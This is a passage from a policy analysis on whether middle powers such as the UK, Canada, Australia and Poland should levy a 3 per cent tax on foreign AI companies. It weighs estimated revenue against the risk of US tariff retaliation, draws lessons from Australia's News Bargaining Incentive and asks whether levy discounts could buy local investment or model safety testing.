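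France's tax raises less despite its higher rate. Tax Foundation puts receipts for 2024 at €756 million, less than 0.06 per cent of French government revenue. The government expected €774 million for 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Digital Tax Derided by Trump Is Backed by French Court* (2025). An amendment in the Assemblée nationale to double the rate cites a forecast of €881 million for 2026, 14 per cent more than the 2025 figure. But the French tax authority's *Les recettes fiscales collectées au 1er semestre 2026* (2026) shows receipts 2.5 per cent lower in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. Payment dates can distort half-year figures, but the forecast looks high.

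Poland's forecast looks more optimistic still. Its digital ministry expects 31.7 billion zlotys over ten years, with annual revenue rising from 1.7 billion in the first year to 4.2 billion in the tenth, according to Rzeczpospolita's *3 proc. podatku cyfrowego od big techów działających w Polsce* (2026). The first-year figure is about €400 million. Spain, which has the same 3 per cent rate and an economy nearly twice as large, collected €375 million in 2024. Spain also has no offsets like those Poland plans for corporate tax and local investment.

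Facebook took in 2 billion zlotys in Poland and paid 11 million in tax, according to *31 mld zł od BigTecha?* (2026), a commentary published on the Polish technology site Spider's Web. Under the draft it would owe 60 million, or 49 million after subtracting the tax it already pays. To collect 1.7 billion, the treasury would need about 35 companies paying 49 million each. Google probably earns more than Facebook in Poland, but few others do.

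### What a 3 per cent AI levy might raise

Trade statistics do not separate AI from other computer services, so any estimate for a single country must start from the AI companies' worldwide sales. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's annualized sales were $80 billion at the end of October 2026. OpenAI's annualized third-quarter revenue was about $40 billion. If a third of both comes from outside the United States, as it did for Anthropic in 2025, foreign customers spend about $40 billion a year on the two companies' products. The table divides that sum among foreign countries in proportion to their GDP, excluding China, where neither company offers its models.

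| Country | Estimated spending on Anthropic and OpenAI | Revenue from a 3% levy |
|---|---|---|
| UK | $2.4bn | $72m |
| Canada | $1.4bn | $42m |
| Australia | $1.1bn | $33m |
| Poland | $0.6bn | $18m |

These rough guesses could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Rich English-speaking countries probably buy more AI than their share of GDP suggests, and Poland may buy less. The total also leaves out the AI that Google and Microsoft sell, much of it bundled with other software. But even if the British figure were twice as high, the levy would raise only about a ninth of what the UK's DST raises.

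### The break-even rule

A levy makes a country richer only to the extent that foreigners pay it. The part that local buyers pay through higher prices goes from one group of residents to the treasury. Against that gain, the country has to set the chance of a tariff multiplied by what the tariff would cost its exporters. The two are equal when the chance of retaliation is:

(f × t × A) ÷ (s × r × X)

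Here f is the share of the levy that foreigners bear, t is the levy's rate and A is the country's spending on imported AI. In the second bracket, s is the share of the tariff that exporters bear by cutting their prices, r is the tariff rate and X is the value of the country's exports to the United States. If retaliation is more likely than this, the country should expect to lose money.

An illustrative country spends $5 billion a year on imported AI. A 3 per cent levy raises $150 million, and if foreigners bear half of it, the country gains $75 million. The country sells $60 billion of goods a year to the United States, and its exporters bear a fifth of any tariff. A 10 per cent tariff on all those goods costs the exporters $1.2 billion a year, so the levy yields an expected net gain only if the chance of retaliation is below about 6 per cent. With a 100 per cent tariff, the exporters lose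 $12 billion a year and the break-even chance is about 0.6 per cent.

The break-even chance depends heavily on the share of the tariff that exporters bear, which is an assumption. Most studies of the American tariffs of 2018 and 2019 found that importers in the United States paid nearly all of them. If exporters bore only a twentieth of the 10 per cent tariff, the break-even chance would rise to 25 per cent. But if local buyers paid the whole levy, the country would gain nothing from it and should accept no risk of retaliation.

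The $1.2 billion also excludes lost sales. Suppose Americans buy 2 per cent less of the country's exports for every 1 per cent rise in price. A 10 per cent tariff raises the prices they pay by about 8 per cent, so the country loses 16 per cent of its sales to them, or $9.6 billion. Its workers and factories can switch to other customers or products, so the true loss is smaller. If that loss is a tenth of the lost sales, the tariff costs the country about $2 billion in all, and the break-even chance falls to about 4 per cent.

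The simple rule is less reliable for a 100 per cent tariff, because most exporters would leave the American market rather than cut their prices by a fifth. If they found other buyers and the country lost only a tenth of those exports' value, the tariff would cost $6 billion and the break-even chance would be 1.25 per cent. If factories closed and the country lost half the value, the break-even chance would fall to 0.25 per cent.

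The levy looks much better if the United States sizes its tariff to collect what the levy collects, roughly as it proposed in 2021. A 25 per cent tariff on $600 million of goods would raise $150 million, of which exporters would bear $30 million. The importing country would still be $45 million better off, so the levy is worthwhile even if retaliation is certain. Its government could compensate the exporters in full and keep $120 million for other spending. The levy could not fund full compensation after a broad 10 per cent tariff, which would cost exporters eight times what the levy raised.

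How the United States sets the penalty also affects the choice of rate. Under the 2021 approach, a lower levy would lead to a smaller tariff. But in June 2026 President Trump threatened a 100 per cent tariff whatever the rate of the tax. A government that took him at his word would expect a 1 per cent levy to carry the same risk as a 3 per cent levy but raise a third as much revenue.

### Canada, Poland, the UK and Australia

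The next table applies the rule to four middle powers, using the spending estimates above and rounded American import figures for 2024. The other assumptions are the same as in the example, including that foreigners bear half the levy and exporters bear a fifth of the tariff.

| Country | Goods sold to the US | Break-even chance, 10% tariff | Break-even chance, 100% tariff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | $17bn | 4.9% | 0.5% |
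| Poland | $13bn | 3.5% | 0.3% |
| UK | $68bn | 2.6% | 0.3% |
| Canada | $410bn | 0.3% | 0.03% |

Canada could hardly justify an AI levy for the revenue. The levy would raise about $21 million and risk a 10 per cent US tariff that would cost Canada $8.2 billion a year. Canada's best protection is that Americans depend on some of its exports, particularly crude oil. In 2025 the United States charged a lower tariff on Canadian energy than on most other Canadian goods.

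Australia has the least to lose relative to its AI spending. The UK's position is somewhat worse than it appears, because the table leaves out its services exports, which the United States could also penalise.

Przemysław Pająk argues in the Spider's Web commentary that Poland has much more to lose than France or Germany, which are big enough to withstand a confrontation. Poland does have less weight in a dispute, but it sells the United States far less than either country does, and many of its products reach American customers as parts inside German cars and machines. A tariff on Polish goods alone would not normally apply to those parts, because customs officials treat a car assembled in Germany as German.

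Growth in AI spending would improve all these figures. If each country's spending doubled every year while its exports stayed the same, the break-even chance for a 10 per cent tariff would reach 50 per cent after about three and a half years in Australia and about four in Poland and the UK. Annual doubling is not absurd, given that Sacra estimates Anthropic's annualised revenue at only $9 billion at the end of 2025. Canada would need nearly eight years, and by then it would be spending about 12 per cent of its present GDP on foreign AI.

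The risk of retaliation would probably grow with the revenue. The lobby group CCIA already cites rising DST receipts as a reason to use Section 301. In a statement published by Wham, its vice-president for digital trade, Jonathan McHale, says these taxes are "not a plateau, they are a ramp". If revenue from an AI levy doubled every year, it would rise faster than DST receipts and give the CCIA more reason to object.

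### How believable is a 100 per cent tariff?

Herzfeld asks how realistic Trump's threats can be when DSTs generally affect only a few companies, at low rates, on a limited set of transactions. She had already written in August 2025 that the administration's posture on such taxes had "more bark than bite", as quoted by the accounting firm Eide Bailly. Trump had ordered several agencies to investigate foreign taxes early in his second term, but months after the deadline they had produced little.

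If the June 2026 threat covered existing taxes as well as new ones, it applied to many countries. Roughly eighteen have a DST, according to the University of Maryland's Smith School of Business (2026). EconoFact also lists narrower taxes on streaming or advertising in Denmark and Hungary, and Spider's Web reports that Poland itself already charges streaming services 1.5 per cent. On that reading, the tariff would have doubled the import cost of everything from the UK, France and Italy, which together sold Americans about $200 billion of goods in 2024.

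A tariff that high would do a lot of damage in the United States. In the illustrative example, a 10 per cent tariff would cost American buyers about $4 billion a year in higher prices on the goods they still bought, while the US Treasury would collect about $5 billion. The United States might come out slightly ahead, because foreign exporters would pay part of the tariff. Under the same assumptions about demand, a 100 per cent tariff in response to a levy that raises $150 million would stop Americans from buying the country's goods altogether. The Treasury would collect nothing, and buyers would lose about $15 billion a year in value.

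A broad tariff of 10 or even 25 per cent is therefore more credible than one of 100 per cent. Two days after Herzfeld's article came out, the United States announced its 25 per cent tariff on Brazil, though not over a DST.

A threat can also succeed even if no tariff follows, as Canada's case showed. TaxProf Blog's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariffs in Response to European DSTs* (2026) suggests that Trump's June post itself "probably counts as a success".

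Herzfeld's evidence makes a 100 per cent tariff look unlikely, but a finance ministry needs to know how unlikely. Suppose the illustrative country puts the probability of no retaliation at 70 per cent, of a proportionate tariff at 25 per cent, of a broad 10 per cent tariff at 4 per cent and of a 100 per cent tariff at 1 per cent. Its expected annual loss is $7.5 million from the proportionate tariff, $48 million from the broad one and $120 million from the largest, for a total of about $175 million, more than twice the $75 million gain. If the threat of the largest tariff is a bluff, the expected loss falls to about $55 million and the levy yields a net gain. Seven years of disputes over DSTs provide far too little evidence to distinguish a 1 per cent chance from zero.

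### The option of backing down

These sums assume that the tariff lasts all year, but a government can withdraw its levy, as Canada did with its DST. If the illustrative country withdrew its levy in response to any broad tariff, and the United States lifted the tariff within a month, a 10 per cent tariff would cost exporters $100 million and a 100 per cent tariff $1 billion. With the same probabilities as before, the expected loss, including lost levy revenue, would fall to about $25 million a year, well below what the levy would raise.

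This is the best financial argument for trying a levy, but it depends on the United States lifting the tariff. After seeing a country give way once, American negotiators might ask for something else before removing it. Something similar happened to the EU in June 2026. Trump had threatened a 25 per cent tariff on European cars if the EU did not approve its trade deal by 4 July. American Action Forum's *The Shipment* notes that the approval made that threat unnecessary. The threat over digital taxes came a day later. Some losses would also outlast the tariff, since an American shop that has switched to a Vietnamese furniture maker may not switch back.

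A government that wanted to keep this option could write the levy so that a minister can suspend it without a new law. It should also avoid committing the revenue to pensions or salaries, because that would make repeal harder. But both steps make the levy easier to withdraw, which gives trading partners more reason to threaten tariffs over it.

### Acting together

Joint action helps only if it makes a tariff less likely, smaller or easier for exporters to pass on, because revenue and the exports at risk otherwise grow in the same proportion. If ten countries like the one in the example adopt the levy, they gain $750 million between them and put $600 billion of exports at risk, so the levy still pays only if the chance of a 10 per cent tariff is below about 6 per cent.

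Exporters could probably pass on more of a tariff if it covered a whole group of countries rather than theirs alone. If the United States puts a tariff only on Polish furniture, American shops can buy from Lithuania, and Polish manufacturers have to absorb much of the cost or lose the order. If the tariff covers furniture from the whole EU, the shops have fewer alternatives and pay more of it. Suppose exporters bear half of a tariff aimed at their country alone but a fifth of one aimed at the whole group. Joining the group then raises the break-even chance of retaliation from 2.5 per cent to about 6 per cent.

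Higher costs for American buyers should also make the United States more reluctant to act. The EU can add to those costs under its 2023 anti-coercion law, which allows it to restrict trade, including in services, with a country that uses economic pressure to change EU or national policy. Poland could not impose such restrictions alone, because the EU sets its trade policy. Aslak Berg of the Centre for European Reform, a think tank, says the EU "cannot accept" the precedent of making access to the American market depend on following American preferences (Berg (2026), in *Trump targets EU digital taxes with 100% tariff threat*).

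But ten levies take ten times as much from American companies as one does, which gives the United States a stronger reason to retaliate. A tariff on the whole EU would also apply to German cars that contain Polish parts, so Poland's exposure would be well above $13 billion.

Members of a group would also risk very different losses. Ireland sends about a third of its goods exports to the United States, compared with about 3 per cent for Poland. If EU countries shared the revenue according to their AI spending, Ireland's share of the risk would far exceed its share of the money. Members could set aside part of the levy to compensate exporters, but that would cover the losses only if the tariff were proportionate.

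A looser group that included Canada, the UK and Australia would be even harder to hold together. Canada's break-even chance is about a tenth of the UK's, so Canada would have the most reason to accept a separate deal at the first serious threat.

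## What bargaining power a levy gives over foreign AI companies

Even if a levy's revenue doesn't seem to justify the risk, the levy could still be worth having if the government can bargain with it. The government could offer to remove it in return for concessions from Washington, or discount it for AI companies that, for example, build local data centres, guarantee access, submit models for safety testing or pay for local content.

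One levy is unlikely to do all of this and also raise money. A finance ministry wants a tax with few exemptions that lasts for decades, while a trade negotiator wants one that American companies dislike and parliament can repeal quickly. A discount works best when every company earns it, but then the treasury collects nothing. If the government later trades the levy away, the discount ends too, and a company that promised a data centre in return for it has less reason to finish building.

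### Trading the levy for concessions from Washington

Some tax lawyers expect governments to give up their digital services taxes (DSTs) for better trade terms. Moroses (2026), in *Digital Services Taxes May Give Leverage In US Trade Deals*, quotes Sandy Bhogal of the law firm Gibson Dunn, who thinks the British government would be "loath" to lose its tax but would drop it for a comprehensive deal, which he says would replace the revenue "in a heartbeat".

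Any tariff cut offered in return for dropping the tax would have to be generous. If exporters bear a fifth of any tariff by cutting their prices, removing a 10 per cent tariff on all British goods would save them about $1.4 billion a year, while the tax raised about $1.2 billion in 2025. Exporters would also sell more, but the treasury would have to replace the lost revenue.

Governments that traded away such taxes in the past got much less. The seven that settled with Washington in 2021 only got rid of tariffs that their own taxes had provoked, and none is known to have won a concession it could not have had without the tax. Canada gave up its DST to restart trade talks, but Moroses reports that the talks had largely stalled by January 2026.

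A government can also offer a promise never to introduce a tax in exchange for trade concessions, as Cambodia, Malaysia and others did in their trade deals. Such a promise costs nothing to administer and may be the better bargain for a country that has no levy yet. Robert Chase of the law firm Eversheds Sutherland told Moroses that it is uncertain whether the wording of such deals covers digital services taxes. Bhogal warns that a country that seeks "inventive" ways around its promise gives the United States a grievance to use against it. A new tax on AI subscriptions could easily look like such a workaround.

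Repealing an AI levy would also be a small concession to offer the United States. A 3 per cent British levy would raise an estimated $72 million, about what the United States would collect from a 0.1 per cent tariff on British goods. If Washington cared only about the money, it would give up no more than that in return for repeal. It may care more about the precedent, since the same levy in every foreign country would cost Anthropic and OpenAI about $1.2 billion a year. But rewarding the first country to repeal a levy would give others a reason to introduce one, whereas threatening that country would not.

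American officials understand this kind of bargaining well. In a talk on 3 December, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that low trade barriers had left the United States with "very little leverage" and that Trump's tariffs had created that leverage (transcript in Furman 2026, *Jamieson Greer at the IOP Forum*). A country that introduces an AI levy in order to trade it away is using the same method with far less to offer, because a 10 per cent tariff on British goods would collect $6.8 billion a year, more than ninety times as much as the levy.

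### Australia's News Bargaining Incentive

Australia has gone furthest with a levy that companies can avoid by changing their behaviour. Its News Bargaining Incentive, which became law in August 2026, charges large search and social media companies unless they pay local publishers. It replaces rules from 2021 that were meant to make platforms pay for news. Meta responded to those rules by briefly blocking news, then signed deals with several publishers, and the deals expired in 2024 (Chen and Kaye 2026, *Australia to charge Big Tech companies 2% levy*).

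The government first proposed a charge of 2.25 per cent on all of a platform's Australian revenue. In early August 2026 it limited the charge to advertising revenue and raised the rate to 2.5 per cent, expecting to collect about the same amount. On 20 August, the day the law passed, it raised the rate again, to 2.75 per cent, according to CCIA's *Australia's Final News Bargaining Tax Revisions Fail to Address Fundamental Concerns* (2026).

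According to *Changes to Australia's news media bargaining laws* (2026), a summary by the law firm JWS, a group has to pay if it has more than A$250 million of Australian digital advertising revenue and runs either a social network with more than 5 million monthly users in Australia or a search engine with more than 10 million. Reuters' *Australia passes law to levy tech giants that fail to pay* (2026) lists Meta, Google, TikTok and Microsoft's LinkedIn as the likely payers.

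A platform with A$2 billion of Australian advertising revenue would owe a charge of A$55 million. Each dollar it pays a large publisher reduces the charge by A$1.50, and each dollar it pays a small or medium one reduces it by A$2. It could cancel the charge by spending A$36.7 million with large publishers or A$27.5 million with small ones. It needs new spending with at least eight publishing groups, and no group can account for more than a quarter of the reduction.

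Before tax, refusing to deal costs this platform 50 per cent more than paying large publishers, and tax widens the gap. The Australian Taxation Office's *News bargaining incentive* states that companies cannot deduct the charge from their taxable profits, whereas a payment to a publisher should normally count as a business expense. At Australia's 30 per cent corporate tax rate, A$36.7 million of deals would cost a company with enough taxable profit A$25.7 million after tax, less than half the charge.

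If a platform pays the charge, the government distributes the money to news businesses, mainly according to how many journalists they employ. *Meta, Google, TikTok, and LinkedIn now face an Australian news law* (Stan, 2026) describes the charge as a price on refusing to negotiate.

The sums are still modest. Sarah Henderson, an opposition senator, cited a Treasury estimate that the scheme would bring in A$200 million to A$250 million, and said the 2021 deals were worth at least A$250 million a year. By those figures, the threat of a tax would restore roughly what publishers used to receive.

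### Why Australia left out AI

The law excludes search services that rely solely or mainly on large language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, so a company that offers only an AI answer engine owes nothing. Google still owes the charge on advertising in its search engine, including its AI summaries, because the law covers search engines that only use such a model to summarise their results.

Daniel Mulino, the assistant treasurer, explained why in the Australian Treasury's *Interview with Melissa Clarke, AM, ABC Radio National* (2026). He said the government was "leaning in on AI more broadly" and would deal with copyright through a separate process. He defended the narrower tax base similarly, saying Australia did not want to discourage large technology companies from expanding there.

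This matters for any plan to use the Australian method on AI, because the Australian government was willing to annoy Washington over news but still judged that attracting AI investment was worth more than what it could get from AI companies with the same charge. It also means the United States was reacting to a law that does not affect OpenAI or Anthropic.

### The American response and where the law stands

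The Trump administration objected before the law passed. Asked about the draft in May 2026, a White House spokesperson promised to defend American companies from digital taxes and "other forms of foreign extortion" (Gray, 2026, *'Foreign Extortion', White House takes aim at News Bargaining Incentive*). Australia's foreign ministry replied that the charge applies equally to all platforms above the thresholds. That reply is somewhat persuasive because the charge also covers TikTok, which has a Chinese parent company.

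CCIA's more specific complaint is that a tax reduction for buying Australian journalism arguably breaches Australia's free trade agreement with the United States, which forbids either country to make an advantage conditional on using domestic content. But the agreement, like other American ones, lets a government tie an advantage to building facilities or doing research on its territory. A discount for a local data centre should therefore be easier to defend than a discount for local news, although USTR could still call the underlying levy discriminatory.

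Australia also made its charge easier for USTR to attack by backdating it. The charge applies from the financial year 2025–26, which ended on 30 June, almost two months before the law passed. USTR complained about the backdated start of the British DST.

After the vote, the trade group NetChoice and the campaign group Americans for Tax Reform called for a Section 301 investigation. Mulino said the law "would stack up" against one, according to Maguire (2026) in *Australia says Big Tech news tax would withstand US trade probe*. Some Republicans also wanted retaliation, according to Gao (2026) in *Why some US Republicans want to punish Australia over new charges*.

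The law has been in force since 27 August 2026. As of early December, there appears to be no public sign of an American investigation into it or of a publisher deal made to reduce the charge. Three months is too short to conclude that Australia has escaped retaliation.

Australia can take this risk more easily than most middle powers. In April 2025, its prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the news rules were "not up for negotiation" and pointed out that less than 5 per cent of Australia's exports go to the United States (The Australia Institute, 2025).

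### What a discount could buy from an AI company

A discount can save a company no more than the levy it would otherwise pay. Anthropic makes about two thirds of the two companies' combined sales, so its share of the estimated British levy would be about $48 million a year. Anthropic would accept a condition for the discount if meeting it cost less than that, and would otherwise pay the levy.

A large AI data centre costs billions. At 5 per cent interest, a discount of $48 million a year would cover the interest on $960 million. That might sway a company choosing between two equally good sites, but it could not make a bad site attractive. Britain's electricity prices and the wait for a grid connection would probably matter more. The discount would also reward some construction that would have happened anyway. Australia tries to limit this problem by counting only new spending on news, but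 it is hard to tell whether a company would have built a data centre without the tax break.

Guaranteed access would be cheaper for a company to offer. It might promise a year's notice before withdrawing a model that hospitals or ministries rely on, and in ordinary times the promise would cost it little. But this would not protect an importing country from the most serious danger, which is an order from the American government to stop supplying it. Anthropic could not lawfully honour a contract with the British health service if such an order forbade it, whatever discount the company had received.

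Payment for content fits the Australian method best, because a tax office can check invoices. Some companies already pay for content. According to MediaPolicy.ca's *Rumours of demise swirl for the Online News Act* (2026), Meta has AI licensing deals with publishers including Reuters, News Corp and Le Monde, but none with a Canadian publisher. A levy could shift such deals towards smaller countries and languages, where companies have less commercial reason to buy.

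### When a company would leave

A company will stay in a country as long as it can charge a price that, after the levy, covers the cost of serving a customer. Let P be the price at which demand reaches zero, c the cost of serving one customer and t the rate of the levy. The company leaves when t reaches 1 − c/P.

In the earlier straight-line example, demand reaches zero at a price of $40 and a subscriber costs $8 to serve. The company therefore stays until the levy reaches 80 per cent, a rate no government has proposed.

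Scarce computing capacity lowers that limit a great deal. If the same chips could earn $30 from a customer in another country, each local subscriber costs the company $30 in lost sales. The company spends the $8 in either country, so that cost does not affect its choice. It now leaves when the levy reaches 1 − 30/40, or 25 per cent. The table starts from 100 subscribers with ample capacity and no levy, and assumes that the company always picks its most profitable local price.

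| Levy | Subscribers, ample capacity | Gain from staying | Subscribers, scarce capacity | Gain from staying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | $1,600 | 31 | $156 |
| 3% | 99 | $1,528 | 28 | $125 |
| 10% | 97 | $1,361 | 21 | $63 |
| 20% | 94 | $1,125 | 8 | $8 |
| 25% | 92 | $1,008 | 0 | – |
| 50% | 75 | $450 | 0 | – |
| 80% | 0 | – | 0 | – |

A 3 per cent levy does not drive the company out, whether capacity is scarce or ample. But it removes a fifth of the gain from staying when capacity is scarce, compared with less than a twentieth when it is ample. When capacity is scarce, fixed costs such as lawyers and local reporting could therefore exceed the remaining gain in a small market and lead the company to leave.

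The company could also stay in Poland but offer a slightly worse service there. If it charges $24 everywhere and has more customers than it can serve, a Polish subscriber brings in $23.28 after a 3 per cent levy, while an American one still brings in $24. The company might therefore give Polish users tighter limits or launch new models in Poland last.

None of this covers a company that leaves to deter other governments from adopting a levy. Suppose an AI company has $300 million of sales in Poland and keeps 40 per cent of that, or $120 million, after the cost of serving customers. A 3 per cent levy costs it $9 million, so by leaving it gives up $111 million a year. If the same levy in every foreign country would cost it $600 million, leaving Poland is worthwhile only if it makes that outcome at least about 19 percentage points less likely. In the UK, with four times the sales, the figure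 would be 74 points, so a company that wanted to make an example of a country would choose a small one.

### Withdrawals and late launches

Meta's removal of news in Canada is the best-known case of a technology company withdrawing part of its service instead of paying. Canada's Online News Act of 2023 required the largest platforms to pay publishers for news on their services. Meta took news off Facebook and Instagram in Canada that year and has kept it off. Google negotiated an exemption by agreeing to pay C$100 million a year, in a five-year deal that expires in 2029.

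Meta may still win its dispute with the Canadian government. MediaPolicy.ca, a blog hostile to Meta, relays a November 2026 Politico report that the government was close to exempting the company without requiring any payment under the act. Meta would bring back news and start looking for AI licensing deals with publishers of its choice. The report relies on one anonymous official, and the head of the publishers' association doubts it.

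The comparison with AI holds only in part. Meta lost little by dropping news because it could still sell advertisements to Canadians, whereas an AI company could avoid a levy on its sales only by ceasing to sell. Australia learned from the Canadian dispute and wrote its charge to apply whether or not a platform carries news. When asked if platforms might still drop news, Mulino said Australia was too large and profitable a market.

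AI companies have often launched products late in Europe. Anthropic opened Claude to the public in the United States and the UK in July 2023 but didn't bring it to the EU until May 2024. In June 2024 Apple announced that it would hold back its AI features from the EU, citing the Digital Markets Act, and it released them there in April 2025. Meta also postponed its AI assistant in Europe in June 2024, after the Irish data regulator objected to its plans to train on users' posts, and launched it in March 2025.

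Regulation was the stated reason in the last two cases, and no AI company is known to have left a country because of a tax. All three products arrived within a year, but the delays show that companies will hold products back even from a market as large as the EU when a rule might force them to change a product. A 3 per cent levy only raises their tax bill, which gives them less reason to delay. Google and Meta still sell advertising in all five European countries that tax it.

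### What strengthens an importing country and what weakens it

The GDP-based estimate used earlier puts Poland at about half a per cent of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined sales, Australia at 1 per cent and the UK at 2 per cent. It puts the whole EU at about a tenth. Any company would be reluctant to give up a tenth of its sales, and if the levy applied across the EU, a company could not punish one small member state to deter the others.

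Competition between the companies also strengthens Poland's bargaining position. If Anthropic left Poland, its customers would move to OpenAI or Google, and some would never return. The companies could avoid this by leaving together, but agreeing to do so would risk an antitrust case.

Open-weight models reduce the harm a foreign AI company would do by leaving. Suppose a Polish firm spends $1 million a year on Claude and gets $2 million of value from it, a gain of $1 million. If Kimi K3 would give it $1.3 million of value for $400,000, the firm would still gain $900,000 without Claude. Anthropic's departure would then cost the firm $100,000 a year plus the trouble of switching, compared with the full $1 million if it had no substitute. Nobody can withdraw a copy the firm has already downloaded, but a country that relied on Kimi K3 would depend on a Chinese company for the next version.

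That example is a favourable case for the importing country. Most OpenRouter traffic went to closed models despite their higher prices, so many customers evidently thought they were worth the extra money. A firm that has built its software and staff training around one model would also need months to switch. The country's bargaining position weakens as it uses more AI, just as the revenue from a levy becomes large enough to matter.

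Dependence on American chips is a deeper weakness. An importing country needs advanced AI chips to run Kimi K3, and most come from American designers whose exports the US government can restrict. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published a rule that would have capped chip exports to most of the world. It exempted 18 allies, including Canada, the UK, Australia and South Korea, but not Poland or Brazil. The rule would also have restricted exports of the most advanced closed models' weights, the files needed to run them. The Trump administration cancelled it in May 2025, before companies had to comply, but a later administration could write another.

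The companies can also call on their own government, as Trump's response to the EU's fine on Google showed. In Canada, Meta's representative is tying the news deal to the country's trade talks with Washington, MediaPolicy.ca reports. Replacing a tax with regulation would not necessarily avoid the problem. In August 2025 Trump complained that digital taxes and regulation "are all designed to harm, or discriminate against ..." (Binkley, 2026, *Trump threatens 100% tax on European imports if countries impose tax*).

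### Can a small levy influence how AI is built?

One argument that a levy can give a middle power some influence over a worldwide product is that companies train each model once and sell it everywhere. Suppose the UK gave up a small tax, Anthropic's $48 million levy, and in return Anthropic let British experts test each new model before release. If the tests cost the company $5 million a year in staff time and computing, it would be $43 million better off. If the experts then found a dangerous flaw and Anthropic fixed it, users in every country would get the safer model.

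Australia's scheme lends this some support. Its charge is under 3 per cent of one kind of revenue, yet refusing to deal still costs a platform more than twice as much, after tax, as paying large publishers. A small levy can make cooperating cheaper than refusing if cooperation reduces the tax by enough.

But testing costs little, and a company might agree to it without a discount. Conditions that would change how AI is built cost far more. Anthropic's annualised sales are $80 billion, or about $6.7 billion a month. If a new model would raise them by 5 per cent, postponing its worldwide release by a month would cost about $330 million. The British discount would pay for a delay of about four days. If every foreign country offered the same 3 per cent discount for the same condition, Anthropic would save $800 million a year, enough to pay for one delay of about ten weeks. That would give governments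 real influence, but dozens of them would have to agree, and they have so far failed to agree on how to tax search engines.

A discount also lets the company refuse the condition and pay the levy instead. This does no harm when the condition is a payment to publishers, since under the Australian scheme they receive the money either way. But it would defeat the purpose of a safety test, because a company that expected to fail would have the most reason to pay the levy and skip the test.

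A legal requirement to test models before selling them would give a government much more bargaining power than a levy discount. In the Polish example above, the company would spend up to $9 million a year to meet a condition that cancelled its levy, but up to $120 million to meet a condition for staying in the market. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, and allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide revenue, or $2.4 billion a year at Anthropic's October 2026 rate of sales. A government that wants safer models would do better to write such a rule, or join one, and use a levy discount to obtain local benefits that a company can provide without changing its model.
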